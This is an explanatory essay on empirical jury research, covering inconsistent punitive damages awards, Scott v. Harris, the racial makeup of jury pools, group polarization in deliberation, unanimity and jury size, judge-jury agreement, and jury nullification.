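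### Why dollars scatter

Psychologists had already seen this kind of scatter in laboratory studies of loudness and brightness. If people can describe a sound with any number they like, one person may call it 10 and another 200. When they hear a louder sound, the first person may say 25 and the second 500. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud. Researchers usually prevent this scatter by assigning a number to one reference sound, called a modulus. Jurors setting punitive damages have no modulus, so each has to invent a scale.

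Suppose two jurors, Ann and Ben, consider three companies. They agree on the order, they would give the same ratings from 0 to 6, and they even agree on how many times worse one company is than another:

| What the company did | Both jurors' rating | Ann's award | Ben's award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was slow to fix a known defect | 2 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Hid the defect from customers | 4 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
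| Hid a defect it knew could kill | 5 | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |

If Ben decides the first case and Ann the second, the company that was slow pays $200,000 and the company that hid the defect pays $100,000. Both jurors would think the company that hid the defect should pay more.

Putting twelve people together doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If half the public were like Ann and half like Ben, about 39 per cent of juries would have a majority of Anns and a median award of $100,000 in the second case, and another 39 per cent would have a majority of Bens and a median of $1 million. The rest would have six of each. Real people's scales vary more gradually, so larger groups help. When Sunstein and colleagues increased their synthetic juries to thirty people, the correlation for dollar awards rose to 0.80.

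A scale from 0 to 6 leaves less room for this kind of scatter because it has a labelled top and bottom. It can also hide disagreement, since two jurors who both choose 6 may want very different punishments.

Participants also took more into account when they set dollar amounts. Company size didn't significantly affect outrage or punishment ratings, but the average award was about $1,010,000 against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, which makes sense if people want the punishment to hurt. The severity of the injury didn't affect outrage, had a small effect on punishment ratings, and raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1,171,000. People therefore seem to let bad luck influence how they punish conduct, even though they can ignore it when judging how outrageous the conduct was.

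Jurors are also at a disadvantage because they see only one case. Each participant judged one case before seeing the other nine, and serious cases seemed less serious and mild ones less mild than they did alongside the others. But judging a case in isolation added far less to the unpredictability of awards than setting them in dollars did.

### Letting jurors rate or rank

Sunstein and colleagues propose that jurors should judge how bad the conduct was and that someone else should set the dollar amount. In one version, jurors would rate the punishment a defendant deserves on a bounded scale. A formula based on a large survey, which officials might repeat every five years, would then convert the rating into dollars and allow for the size of the company.

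The researchers tested this on their own data by measuring how far each synthetic jury's award was from the median award of all participants who had judged that version in dollars. Converting punishment ratings to dollars with a formula came closer to that median than dollar juries did in 25 of the 28 versions, and the dollar juries' error was typically 2.18 times as large. When Joan had a severe injury and the company was medium-sized, the median award was $1 million. Dollar juries missed it by about $913,000 on average, and the formula by about $402,000. But the researchers had fitted the formula to the same participants' answers, so it would probably be less accurate on new cases.

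They prefer a version in which jurors rank the case. The jury would receive perhaps ten short examples without dollar amounts and decide whether the defendant behaved worse than the company in each one. A defendant who behaved worse than six of the ten would score seven. Jurors would not have to agree on what a 4 means, which is also an advantage of asking AI raters to choose the better of two answers. However, whoever selected the examples would have a lot of influence, because a set of appalling cases would make almost any defendant look mild. Jurors might also reject the official order of the examples.

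Under either version, someone has to decide how many dollars a given score is worth. If Ann's and Ben's scales are both arbitrary, the median of everybody's scales is arbitrary too, even if a formula reproduces it reliably. Sunstein and colleagues recognize this and suggest that experts who understand how an award would affect a company could set the conversion instead. Jurors would then control the moral judgment but have very little control over the size of the award.

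A simpler remedy would be to give jurors the missing reference point. When Michael Saks and colleagues told mock jurors about average awards for an injury, or about awards in similar cases, the jurors' own awards for pain and suffering varied much less. American courts have long kept such figures from jurors because they might prejudice the verdict.

### Exxon's money and real verdicts

Exxon helped to pay for the experiment, as the researchers disclosed. It had a stake in the results because a jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. An appeals court eventually reduced the award to $2.5 billion, and the U.S. Supreme Court then cut it to about $500 million (*Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, 2008).

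Justice Souter complained in his opinion of "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards", but added in a footnote that the court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had funded part of it. The ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reported that critics thought he had adopted the researchers' approach anyway.

The funding is a good reason to check the design for choices that suited Exxon, but such choices can't easily explain the main result, which older research on loudness and brightness predicted. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed a book of some twenty related experiments and refused to prejudge them because of the sponsor. He found many of the results convincing but thought the researchers often overstated the case against juries. In particular, he complained that they judged awards by their deterrent effect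 and ignored retribution, another accepted purpose of punitive damages. But retribution doesn't justify erratic awards either, because companies that behave equally badly presumably deserve equal punishment.

The artificial conditions are a more serious problem. Participants read brief descriptions, heard no lawyers and didn't discuss the cases. In a later experiment with 509 mock juries, discussion tended to push punitive awards up. In a real trial, a lawyer may also suggest a sum, and experiments show that this can pull awards towards it. Real jurors may be harder to influence. Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, studied the deliberations in 31 civil cases and found that jurors often considered the plaintiff's demand irrelevant or even outrageous, especially when it was for pain and suffering.

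Real punitive awards are also rarer and smaller than the ones in the experiment. Diamond and Salerno report that in 2005, American state juries awarded punitive damages in fewer than 2 per cent of verdicts in injury and other tort cases. The median award was $55,000.

Real verdicts also seem less erratic. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (1997), Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues examined a year of jury trials in 45 of America's most populous counties and found that punitive awards rose strongly with compensatory awards. They found the same pattern in 25 years of punitive awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Their analysis used a logarithmic scale, so an increase from $10,000 to $100,000 counts as much as one from $1 million to $10 million.

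Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards are fairly predictable on this logarithmic scale, but reply that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". Suppose a company expects to pay $1 million, but the jury could easily award $200,000 or $5 million. The two errors are the same size on the logarithmic scale, but the lower award saves the company $800,000 while the higher one costs it an extra $4 million. A cautious company will worry mostly about the higher award.

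The two sets of results are compatible. The experiment fixed compensation at $200,000 in every case, which removed the main predictor of real awards. In real trials, the compensatory award may act as a modulus if jurors think of punishment as some multiple of it. That would make punitive awards more consistent but not necessarily more just, because a company that hid a deadly defect would pay little if its only victim happened to escape with bruises.

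Scholars kept arguing about the real verdicts. Polinsky (1997), in *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. In *Exxon*, the Supreme Court worried that punitive damages were unpredictable, partly because of ratios of punitive to compensatory damages published by Eisenberg and others. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) replied in *Variability in Punitive Damages* that the high and variable ratio was a statistical artifact and that their findings did not support the Court's concern.

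### Judges' awards and what a sum expresses

If juries are erratic because they lack a reference point, judges may do better, since they see more cases. Hersch and Viscusi (2004), in *Punitive Damages*, found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95 per cent of them made by juries. These jury awards were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages. In a broader sample of state trials from 1996, juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded larger amounts.

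The 95 per cent figure means little without knowing how many of the cases that could have led to such an award went to juries. Selecting only enormous awards also makes any relationship with compensation harder to detect. Diamond and Salerno point out that the parties' choices determine whether a judge or a jury hears a case, so judges and juries may decide quite different disputes.

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel largely avoided that problem in the 1960s by asking judges how they would have decided the jury trials they were presiding over. In civil cases, the judges agreed with the jury about liability 78 per cent of the time. When both found for the plaintiff, juries awarded on average 20 per cent more than the judges would have. That difference is modest, but it is for awards in general and is little evidence of how judges would set punitive damages. A judge who rarely handles punitive damages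 cases also has no fixed scale, and Sunstein and colleagues think judges would need guidelines too.

Hans, who sees awards as expressions of a community's values, has a more favourable view of how jurors arrive at a sum. She and the psychologist Valerie Reyna suggest that jurors first decide whether the defendant is responsible and should pay anything, and then whether the award should be low, medium or high. They then look for a number that seems to them to fit that category. They may use the going rate for an injury if they know it, a figure from the trial, or a sum with symbolic meaning, such as a million dollars.

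This account also helps explain the results of the punitive damages experiment, because people could agree that an award should be high and still choose very different numbers. Synthetic juries' punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the public's median dollar awards, compared with 0.69 for synthetic juries' dollar awards. So Hans may be right that an award expresses a community's judgment, but the amount twelve people choose is a poor measure of that judgment.

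### The police chase in *Scott v. Harris*

Late one evening in March 2001, police near Atlanta clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He refused to stop, and they chased him for several miles on mostly two-lane roads at speeds above 85. Officer Timothy Scott then deliberately rammed his car. The crash paralysed Harris from the neck down, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force.

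The lower courts thought a jury should decide whether Harris had been dangerous enough to justify what the police did. In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the case without a trial, by eight votes to one. After watching a video filmed from the police cars, the majority held that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version of the chase. The court put the video on its website so that the public could judge it. Justice Stevens, the 87-year-old dissenter, saw much less danger in the video. He suggested that his colleagues saw more because they were too young to have learned to drive on two-lane roads.

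Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans and asked them to respond as jurors. Most agreed with the court. About three quarters thought the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car, and 74 per cent thought he was more to blame than the police for the risk to the public. They were more divided over the chase itself, which 45 per cent thought was not worth the danger.

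The answers also differed between groups. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant stronger agreement that the force was justified, white participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51, almost exactly the midpoint. Conservatives averaged 4.80 and liberals 4.01. (Older people saw as much danger in Harris's driving as younger people did, so Stevens was probably wrong about the reason for his disagreement.)

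Kahan and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict how four imaginary jurors would react. Ron is a rich, conservative white businessman from Arizona who respects authority. Bernie is a white professor from Vermont with strongly egalitarian views. Linda is a liberal Black woman from Philadelphia who works in social care, and Pat is average in every respect.

| Predicted share of people like this juror | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
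| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| The police were more at fault than Harris | 2% | 5% | 21% | 36% |
| The chase was not worth the danger | 24% | 44% | 73% | 77% |

These four exaggerate the divisions, because few people combine so many characteristics that point in the same direction. Only about 80 participants were Black, so the estimates for Linda are uncertain. Personal characteristics explained only about 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in answers, so people within each group disagreed a great deal.

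The researchers argue that people unconsciously see facts in a way that suits the values of the groups they belong to. Someone who resents abuses of police power will tend to see a driver in control of his car, while someone who resents defiance of the law will tend to see a menace. The researchers object that the court called the minority's view of the video unreasonable, when it could have given other reasons for ending the case, such as the need for a consistent rule on police chases. They don't claim that Harris would have won, since real jurors would have heard more evidence and argued about it.

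Their criticism is fair, because the test is whether reasonable people could disagree. If a quarter of the public disagrees with the rest, only about 3 per cent of randomly chosen twelve-person juries would start with no dissenters. A court can still hold that a quarter of the public is wrong, but it needs a better argument for that than telling people to watch the video.

### Agreeing on the order but not on the case

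Sunstein and colleagues found that different groups ranked the cases in almost the same order, but they warned that this might be true only for injuries from products. They thought Black people might judge civil rights cases more severely than white people, for example.

We have good reason to expect more division over police chases than over product cases. In the product cases, the researchers told participants what the company had done, whereas people watching the video had to decide for themselves how dangerous Harris was. Attitudes to the police in America are also linked to race and politics, while hardly anyone identifies with a careless manufacturer.

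The two studies also measured different things. A correlation measures whether groups put many cases in the same order, but not whether they agree about any one case. Even in the product cases, women ranked the companies almost exactly as men did but wanted somewhat more punishment.

Suppose two groups rate how justified the police were in using force in four chases. One group gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the other gives 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a rating of 4 or more means that the force was reasonable. The two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated, but the groups reach opposite conclusions about the second chase. If that chase is on trial, jurors from the two groups will disagree about the verdict. Asking them to rank the four chases won't reveal why, because both groups would rank them in the same order.

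## What selection, deliberation and voting rules do to the verdict

People who fill in a questionnaire about a lawsuit answer alone, while jurors have to agree with one another. Before jurors hear the case, chance, court officials and the lawyers for both sides have also removed most of the other potential jurors.

### From the summons to the jury box

An American court begins with a master list, usually of registered voters, licensed drivers or both. It summons people whose names a computer picks at random, but many never appear. Some have moved, some ignore the letter, and others are ineligible or have an accepted excuse. Around 2010 in Sarasota County, Florida, people aged 70 or over could decline to serve, and so could parents who looked after a child under six and didn't work full time. Jurors who lost their wages received $15 a day for the first three days. A night worker in a supermarket,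 who knows how long spilled milk can go unnoticed, might not be able to afford to serve.

The computer then assigns the people who appear to the pool for a particular trial. The judge or the lawyers question them, and the judge removes anyone who can't be impartial, such as a friend of the defendant. Each side can also strike a limited number of people without giving a reason, which lawyers call a peremptory challenge. In Florida, each side gets ten peremptory challenges when the crime is punishable by death or life imprisonment, and six in other felony trials. By one estimate from 2007, American courts summon 32 million people a year and seat 1.5 million, or about one in twenty.

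Lawyers may not strike people because of their race. The U.S. Supreme Court made this rule easier to enforce in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), where a prosecutor had struck all four Black members of the pool and an all-white jury had convicted a Black man of burglary. But a lawyer can usually think of another reason for a strike. Several studies have found that prosecutors are more likely to strike Black people and defence lawyers more likely to strike white people. Even if these strikes balance out and leave the jury with about the same racial mix as the pool, they can change the jury's opinions, because each side removes the people it thinks least likely to favour it. England abolished peremptory challenges under a 1988 law, and Arizona did so in 2022.

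### Chance and race in Florida

Comparing the verdicts of juries with and without Black members is a poor way to measure the effect of jurors' race, because lawyers help choose the juries. A prosecutor with a weak case may use challenges differently from one with a strong case. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson avoided this problem in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2010; journal version 2012) by looking at the jury pool before the lawyers had struck anyone. The pool's composition depended mostly on who happened to turn up that day.

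The study covered 712 felony trials of Black or white defendants in Sarasota and Lake Counties between 2000 and 2010. Each jury had six members and up to two alternates, chosen from a pool of about 27 people. Only 3.9 per cent of the people in the pools were Black, and 36 per cent of the pools had no Black members. The researchers found almost no relationship between a pool's racial mix and the defendant's characteristics or the charges, as one would expect if the pools were assigned by chance.

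When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81 per cent of Black defendants and 66 per cent of white defendants, compared with 71 and 73 per cent when it had at least one. White defendants fared worse when the pool had a Black member, so the change was not a general shift towards leniency. The gap was especially large in drug cases, while the pool's racial mix made no significant difference in property cases.

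A Black juror sat in only about 40 per cent of the trials with a Black person in the pool, which seems too few to explain such a large change. But a Black person who is struck may still affect who sits on the jury, because the prosecutor has one fewer strike to use on others. Suppose a pool has ten people whose chances of voting to convict are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent. The prosecutor strikes the two lowest, the defence strikes the two highest, and the average chance among the remaining six is 50 per cent. Now replace the person at 55 per cent with a Black woman who is even less likely to convict than the person at 5 per cent. The prosecutor strikes her and the person at 5 per cent, so the person at 15 per cent stays and the jury's average falls to 43 per cent.

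Black jurors may also change how other jurors behave. In mock-jury research by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, racially mixed juries deliberated longer than all-white ones and discussed more case facts. Even before discussion began, white members of mixed juries were less likely than those on all-white juries to vote to convict a Black defendant.

Anwar and colleagues could not observe how strong the evidence was, so they can't say which conviction rates were right. If the cases against Black and white defendants were equally strong, juries from pools without Black members required less proof to convict Black defendants than white defendants. The results may not apply in places with many more Black residents, where few jury pools have no Black members.

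Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson later studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (2021). They had no record of jurors' race, so they used the postal districts of about 300,000 people who had answered a summons. A quarter of the districts supplied less than 61 per cent of the potential jurors expected from their adult population, and another quarter supplied more than 139 per cent. Richer and whiter districts were over-represented. Nearly all of this imbalance existed before the lawyers struck anyone, so banning peremptory challenges would not have removed it. A newspaper had reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of the people summoned in the county appeared.

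In Texas, defendants can choose to have the jury set the sentence. In 734 such trials where a life sentence was possible, Black defendants did worse when the jury pool happened to include more people from the over-represented districts. The researchers estimate that equal representation would halve the median sentence for Black defendants and cut their chance of a life sentence by two thirds. The estimate assumes that people who ignore a summons would judge like their neighbours who turn up. The two groups may well differ, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

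### What discussion does to an award

Discussion might reduce some of the scatter in individual judgments, since jurors with extreme views would have to defend them. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this for punitive damages by dividing 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Exxon supported this research too.

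Participants watched an actor read one of fifteen injury cases and also read it themselves. The customer or worker had always won $200,000 in compensation. Each person first wrote down a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum in punitive damages, and then the jury had half an hour to agree unanimously. Afterwards they did the same again on the other scale. On the rating scale 91 per cent of juries reached a verdict, compared with 82 per cent for dollars. These are the results for six of the cases:

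| What happened | Mean rating, individuals | Mean rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container of molten sulphur failed and injured a seaman | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Child swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Train hit a car at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
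| Baldness cure damaged a man's skin | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Secretary fell ill from a computer monitor's radiation | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Child playing with matches set his pyjamas alight | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

After deliberation, ratings rose in the ten most serious cases and fell in the five mildest. Psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned after they discuss an issue. Awards rose steeply in the serious cases but did not fall in the mild ones, partly because many were already at zero. In 21 per cent of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen alone.

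Deliberation made dollar awards less predictable. The standard deviation of the juries' awards was about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median awards of their members. Schkade and colleagues show that this happened mainly because the juries' awards were higher, and higher awards vary more. The discussions themselves added little random variation. Juries that gave the same punishment rating still awarded very different sums. Among those that chose a rating of 4, meaning "substantial" punishment, the middle 80 per cent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million.

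### Why groups move, and whether they should

Polarization also occurs outside juries and on questions that don't involve money. Researchers first noticed it in the 1960s, when groups discussing risky choices often ended up favouring more risk than their members had individually. Later experiments found that groups of cautious people became more cautious. In another study, white people who were inclined towards racial prejudice gave more prejudiced answers after talking to one another, while those who weren't gave less prejudiced ones.

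The two main explanations both have considerable experimental support. One is that people compare themselves with others. A juror who sees herself as tough on careless companies may think $500,000 is a tough award until she hears that two others want $1 million, and then raise her figure to remain tougher than they are. Experiments have found that simply learning other people's positions can cause a shift, even without any argument.

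The other explanation is that jurors hear new arguments. Suppose each of six jurors has thought of two reasons to punish the company and one reason to be lenient, and no two jurors have thought of the same reason. After the discussion, each knows twelve reasons to punish and six to be lenient, so the difference has grown from one reason to six. By contrast, if a group divides equally between opposite extremes, its members tend to move towards the middle.

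Neither explanation accounts for why dollar awards rise so much more than they fall. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the published version of the research, attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. It is easy to say that a rich company won't notice half a million dollars, but harder to argue for a smaller sum without seeming to excuse what the company did. The asymmetry may depend on the question. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that mock juries in criminal cases tended to acquit when they began evenly divided, presumably because a juror who favors acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

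Requiring unanimity might also push awards up if the jurors who want the most are the most stubborn. Schkade and colleagues doubt this because other groups polarize whether or not they have to reach a decision, and because many verdicts were at or above the highest individual figure. But the 21 per cent of verdicts in that range include some that only equalled the highest figure, and a stubborn juror could account for those, though not for the ones above it.

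A shift in jurors' views during deliberation can be justified. Suppose six jurors start with no view on whether a company hid a defect, and each then notices a different, independent piece of evidence that makes it twice as likely as not that the company did. Together the six pieces make it 64 times as likely as not, so the jurors should be surer after deliberating than any of them was before. If all six had noticed the same piece, hearing it repeated should not change their confidence. An observer who sees only the votes before and after deliberation can't tell which of these happened.

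This defence works best for questions of fact. It applies less easily to the sulphur case, where every participant had the same short description and the median award rose from $1.5 million to $10 million. The jurors may have thought of good reasons for a much larger punishment, but their ratings of how much punishment the company deserved had barely changed. Schkade and colleagues accept that nobody can show the juries' awards were worse than the individuals' without an independent theory of the right award. They can show only that the juries' awards were less predictable.

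Real jurors also have much more to sort out than the participants did. Diamond and Salerno report that in recorded deliberations of Arizona civil juries, many jurors began with only tentative views of what had happened and built an account by comparing their impressions of the witnesses. A juror who has not yet decided whether the shop's staff saw the milk has no firm view for deliberation to make more extreme.

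### How many must agree

Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) and other early studies found that the side with the most votes on the first ballot won in about 90 per cent of cases, according to *Jury Research in America*. Deliberation may matter more than this figure suggests, because juries often talk before they vote, and the first ballot may already reflect the discussion that persuaded people.

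If the majority nearly always wins, we might expect little to change when the law doesn't require unanimity. Louisiana and Oregon long allowed juries to convict people of serious crimes by ten votes to two. A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by that margin. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious crime. Justice Gorsuch's opinion traced Louisiana's rule to an 1898 constitutional convention whose leaders wanted to make Black jurors' votes meaningless. A year later, the Court refused to apply the decision to federal challenges by prisoners whose ordinary appeals had ended.

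The voting rule matters most to jurors in a small minority. Suppose 15 per cent of the people who could serve would doubt a defendant's guilt. If jurors were picked at random, 14 per cent of twelve-person juries would start with no doubters and could convict at once under either rule. Another 59 per cent would start with one or two. A ten-to-two rule would let those juries convict without addressing the doubts. Under *Ramos*, which requires unanimity, the other jurors would have to persuade the doubters, give way to them or fail to reach a verdict.

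Most juries that convict by majority vote would probably still convict if they had to be unanimous, so requiring unanimity may change the discussion more often than the result. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries and gave them different voting rules. The juries that had to be unanimous talked for longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly, but were also more likely to end without a verdict.

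The unanimity rule in *Ramos* doesn't apply to civil trials in state courts, where juries decide most American negligence cases. In California, for example, nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. Nine jurors can therefore find for a shop without answering the three who think a careful shopkeeper would have mopped up sooner.

### Six jurors or twelve

In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal jury of five was too small, though it had accepted juries of six in 1970. The five jurors had convicted the manager of an adult cinema in Atlanta of showing an obscene film. Justice Blackmun relied on research suggesting that smaller groups deliberate less well, make less consistent decisions and include fewer members of minorities. Much of that research compared groups of six with groups of twelve, so it was evidence against the six-person juries the court had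 already approved. Justice Powell agreed with the result but objected to Blackmun's reliance on "numerology".

If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the people who could serve, and jurors are chosen at random, a jury of six has about a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of including no one from that minority. For a jury of twelve, the chance is about 28 per cent (0.9¹²).

| Minority members on the jury | Jury of six | Jury of twelve |
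| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 28% |
| One | 35% | 38% |
| Two or more | 11% | 34% |

The last row of the table may matter as much as the first. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about a line's length, but did so much less if even one other person gave the right answer. When the court accepted six-person juries in 1970, it thought that one dissenter among six jurors would stand up to the majority about as well as two among twelve. Asch's results suggest that the two would do better because each has an ally. The table applies to minorities of opinion as well as of race, so it also covers a view of reasonable care held by one person in ten.

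In the Florida counties, where Black people made up 3.9 per cent of the jury pools, a randomly drawn jury of six has a 79 per cent chance of having no Black members. With twelve jurors, the chance would be 62 per cent.

Michael Saks, a legal psychologist, argues that larger juries are also more predictable. If an award were just the average of what the jurors wanted, awards by juries of six would vary about 41 per cent more than awards by juries of twelve, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the group's size. MacCoun has objected that juries are not random samples. Another reason for doubt is that deliberation moved the awards of the 509 mock juries away from the average of what their members wanted. Those juries were all small, though, so the experiment can't show whether deliberation would have moved the awards of twelve-person juries as far as those of six-person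 juries.

### How often a judge would have agreed

Selection, discussion and voting rules could all lead a jury to a different verdict from a judge's. Kalven and Zeisel compared juries' verdicts with those judges preferred in 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s, covering 555 judges. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. In both sets of figures, half of the hung juries count as acquittals and half as convictions.

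| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The two rates of agreement, 75 and 78 per cent, are similar even though juries had become much more representative in the meantime and defendants had gained a right to a lawyer in serious cases. But judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would often agree by chance. If they had convicted at the rates in the table but chosen which defendants to convict independently and at random, they would still have agreed in about 61 per cent of trials in both periods.

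When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the 1950s they disagreed in 22 per cent of trials, and the jury was more lenient in 19 per cent. In the later trials, the figures were 25 and 19 per cent. Judges and juries agreed in 88 per cent of trials in Los Angeles and 89 per cent in Phoenix, but in only 66 per cent in the Bronx and 64 per cent in Washington. Prosecutors may have brought different kinds of cases to trial in those places, so the figures don't show that Bronx juries were unusual. In Phoenix, juries were slightly harsher than judges, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

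Eisenberg and colleagues also asked judges and jurors to rate the evidence from 1 to 7, with 7 as the strongest case for conviction. When judges rated it 4, they would have convicted 65 per cent of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. When judges rated it 5, they would have convicted in over 90 per cent of trials, while juries convicted in nearly 80 per cent. The pattern was similar when close cases were identified by the jurors' ratings instead. This is good evidence that juries require more proof than judges do to convict.

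The judges' answers in Kalven and Zeisel's study had no consequences for the defendants, so the judges might have been more careful if the decisions had been theirs. Kalven and Zeisel also asked them to answer before hearing the jury's verdict but, as Diamond and Salerno point out, didn't ask whether they had done so. Agreement between judge and jury doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because both can believe the same lying witness.

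### When the evidence is close

To explain the lenient verdicts, Kalven and Zeisel proposed that when the evidence is close, jurors' doubts free them to follow their feelings about the defendant or the law. This is known as the liberation hypothesis. A jury might acquit a likeable first offender on evidence that would have led it to convict an unpleasant one. On this account, the jurors don't openly defy the law, and may not notice that their values have affected how they see the facts.

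Kalven and Zeisel asked judges why juries had disagreed with them, and from the answers attributed 54 per cent of the disagreement to the evidence and 40 per cent to feelings about the defendant or the law. However, judges may not be very good at explaining juries. In the later trials, they predicted the jury's verdict correctly 81 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent of the time when they predicted an acquittal.

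In *Liberation Reconsidered*, Farrell and Givelber (2010) used jurors' answers from 289 of the later trials. Jurors had rated how close the evidence was, how fair they thought the law and the legally correct outcome were, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant and how much they worried about the consequences of convicting. Judge and jury did disagree more often in close cases. They agreed in 91 per cent of trials that the jury thought were clear, but in only 59 per cent of those it thought were close.

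The jurors' feelings didn't explain these disagreements very well. When the jury thought the case was close, neither sympathy nor doubts about the law predicted an acquittal the judge opposed. When the judge thought the case was close, jurors who considered the law unfair were more likely to acquit against the judge's view, as the hypothesis predicts. But juries generally reported more sympathy for defendants they convicted than for those they acquitted, perhaps because they answered after the verdict, when acquitted defendants no longer needed sympathy.

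A clean criminal record was the best predictor that a jury would acquit against the judge's view. This happened for 30 per cent of defendants without a record and 13.5 per cent of those with one. A clean record can make a denial more believable, but it can also make jurors want to spare someone a first conviction, so the gap does not establish Farrell and Givelber's conclusion that juries simply evaluate evidence differently from judges. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair found in Kalven and Zeisel's original data that judges were much more likely to think the jury had sympathized with a defendant who had no record. The later trials included only 49 acquittals that the judge opposed, so the two effects would be hard to separate even with better questions. An earlier study of 38 sexual assault trials found that jurors' feelings mattered mainly when the evidence was most evenly balanced.

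The hypothesis is plausible but has weaker support than its fame suggests. It also makes less sense outside criminal law, because it treats jurors' use of their values as a departure from the judge's instructions. Farrell and Givelber note that jurors in civil cases are often invited to use their values, for example to decide whether someone behaved unreasonably, and that civil juries are about as likely to be harsher than the judge as they are to be more lenient. A juror who thinks twenty minutes is too long to leave milk on a shop floor may be expressing a value, but she is also following the instruction on reasonable care.

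## Jury nullification

Jurors' values can also lead them to defy the judge's instructions. In jury nullification, jurors believe the prosecution has proved the charge but acquit the defendant because they reject the law or its use in that case.

Outsiders rarely see a jury nullify. Hannaford-Agor and Hans (2003), in *Nullification at Work?*, describe an exception from the 1980s, when a Wisconsin court let a television crew film a jury's deliberations. The defendant, a man of limited mental capacity, had possessed a gun illegally. The jurors had little doubt about the evidence, but they said openly that they disagreed with applying the law to him, and they acquitted him.

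### Why an acquittal is final

Nobody can tell from a general verdict whether the jurors doubted a witness or disliked the law. Even if their reasons come out later, the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence. Diamond, in *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined*, points out that a court can't reverse an acquittal even if it is convinced that the jury ignored the law. Unlike in a negligence case, the judge can direct a verdict only for the defendant. (A company training an AI system has more control, since it can discard the judgments of raters who reject its guidelines.)

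Judges could still discourage nullification if they could punish jurors for it, as English judges once did. In 1670 a London court tried the Quakers William Penn and William Mead for preaching to an unlawful assembly in Gracechurch Street. The court ordered the jurors to convict, but they refused. It fined them forty marks each, about £27, and sent them to Newgate Prison until they paid.

One of the jurors, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment in the Court of Common Pleas. He won, and *Bushell's Case* established that courts may not punish jurors for their verdicts. Chief Justice Vaughan reasoned that a judge can't know that a verdict is wrong, because jurors may believe different witnesses or know things about the case that the judge doesn't. His argument also protects jurors who defy the law, because a judge can't distinguish them from jurors who see the facts differently.

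### A power but not a right

Early American judges gave juries considerable say over the law. In *Georgia v. Brailsford* (1794), Chief Justice Jay told a jury that courts were presumably the best judges of law, but that the jurors had a right to decide both law and fact. Hannaford-Agor and Hans write that courts later withdrew this right because judges became better trained and because people who could vote out their lawmakers seemed to have less need to overrule them as jurors.

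The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question for federal courts in *Sparf v. United States* (1895). Two sailors stood trial for murdering their ship's second mate, and the jurors asked whether they could convict them of manslaughter instead. The judge replied that nothing in the evidence would justify it. Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, approved of this answer and held that jurors have a duty to apply the law as the judge explains it and no right to ignore it, even though they are able to return a verdict that does.

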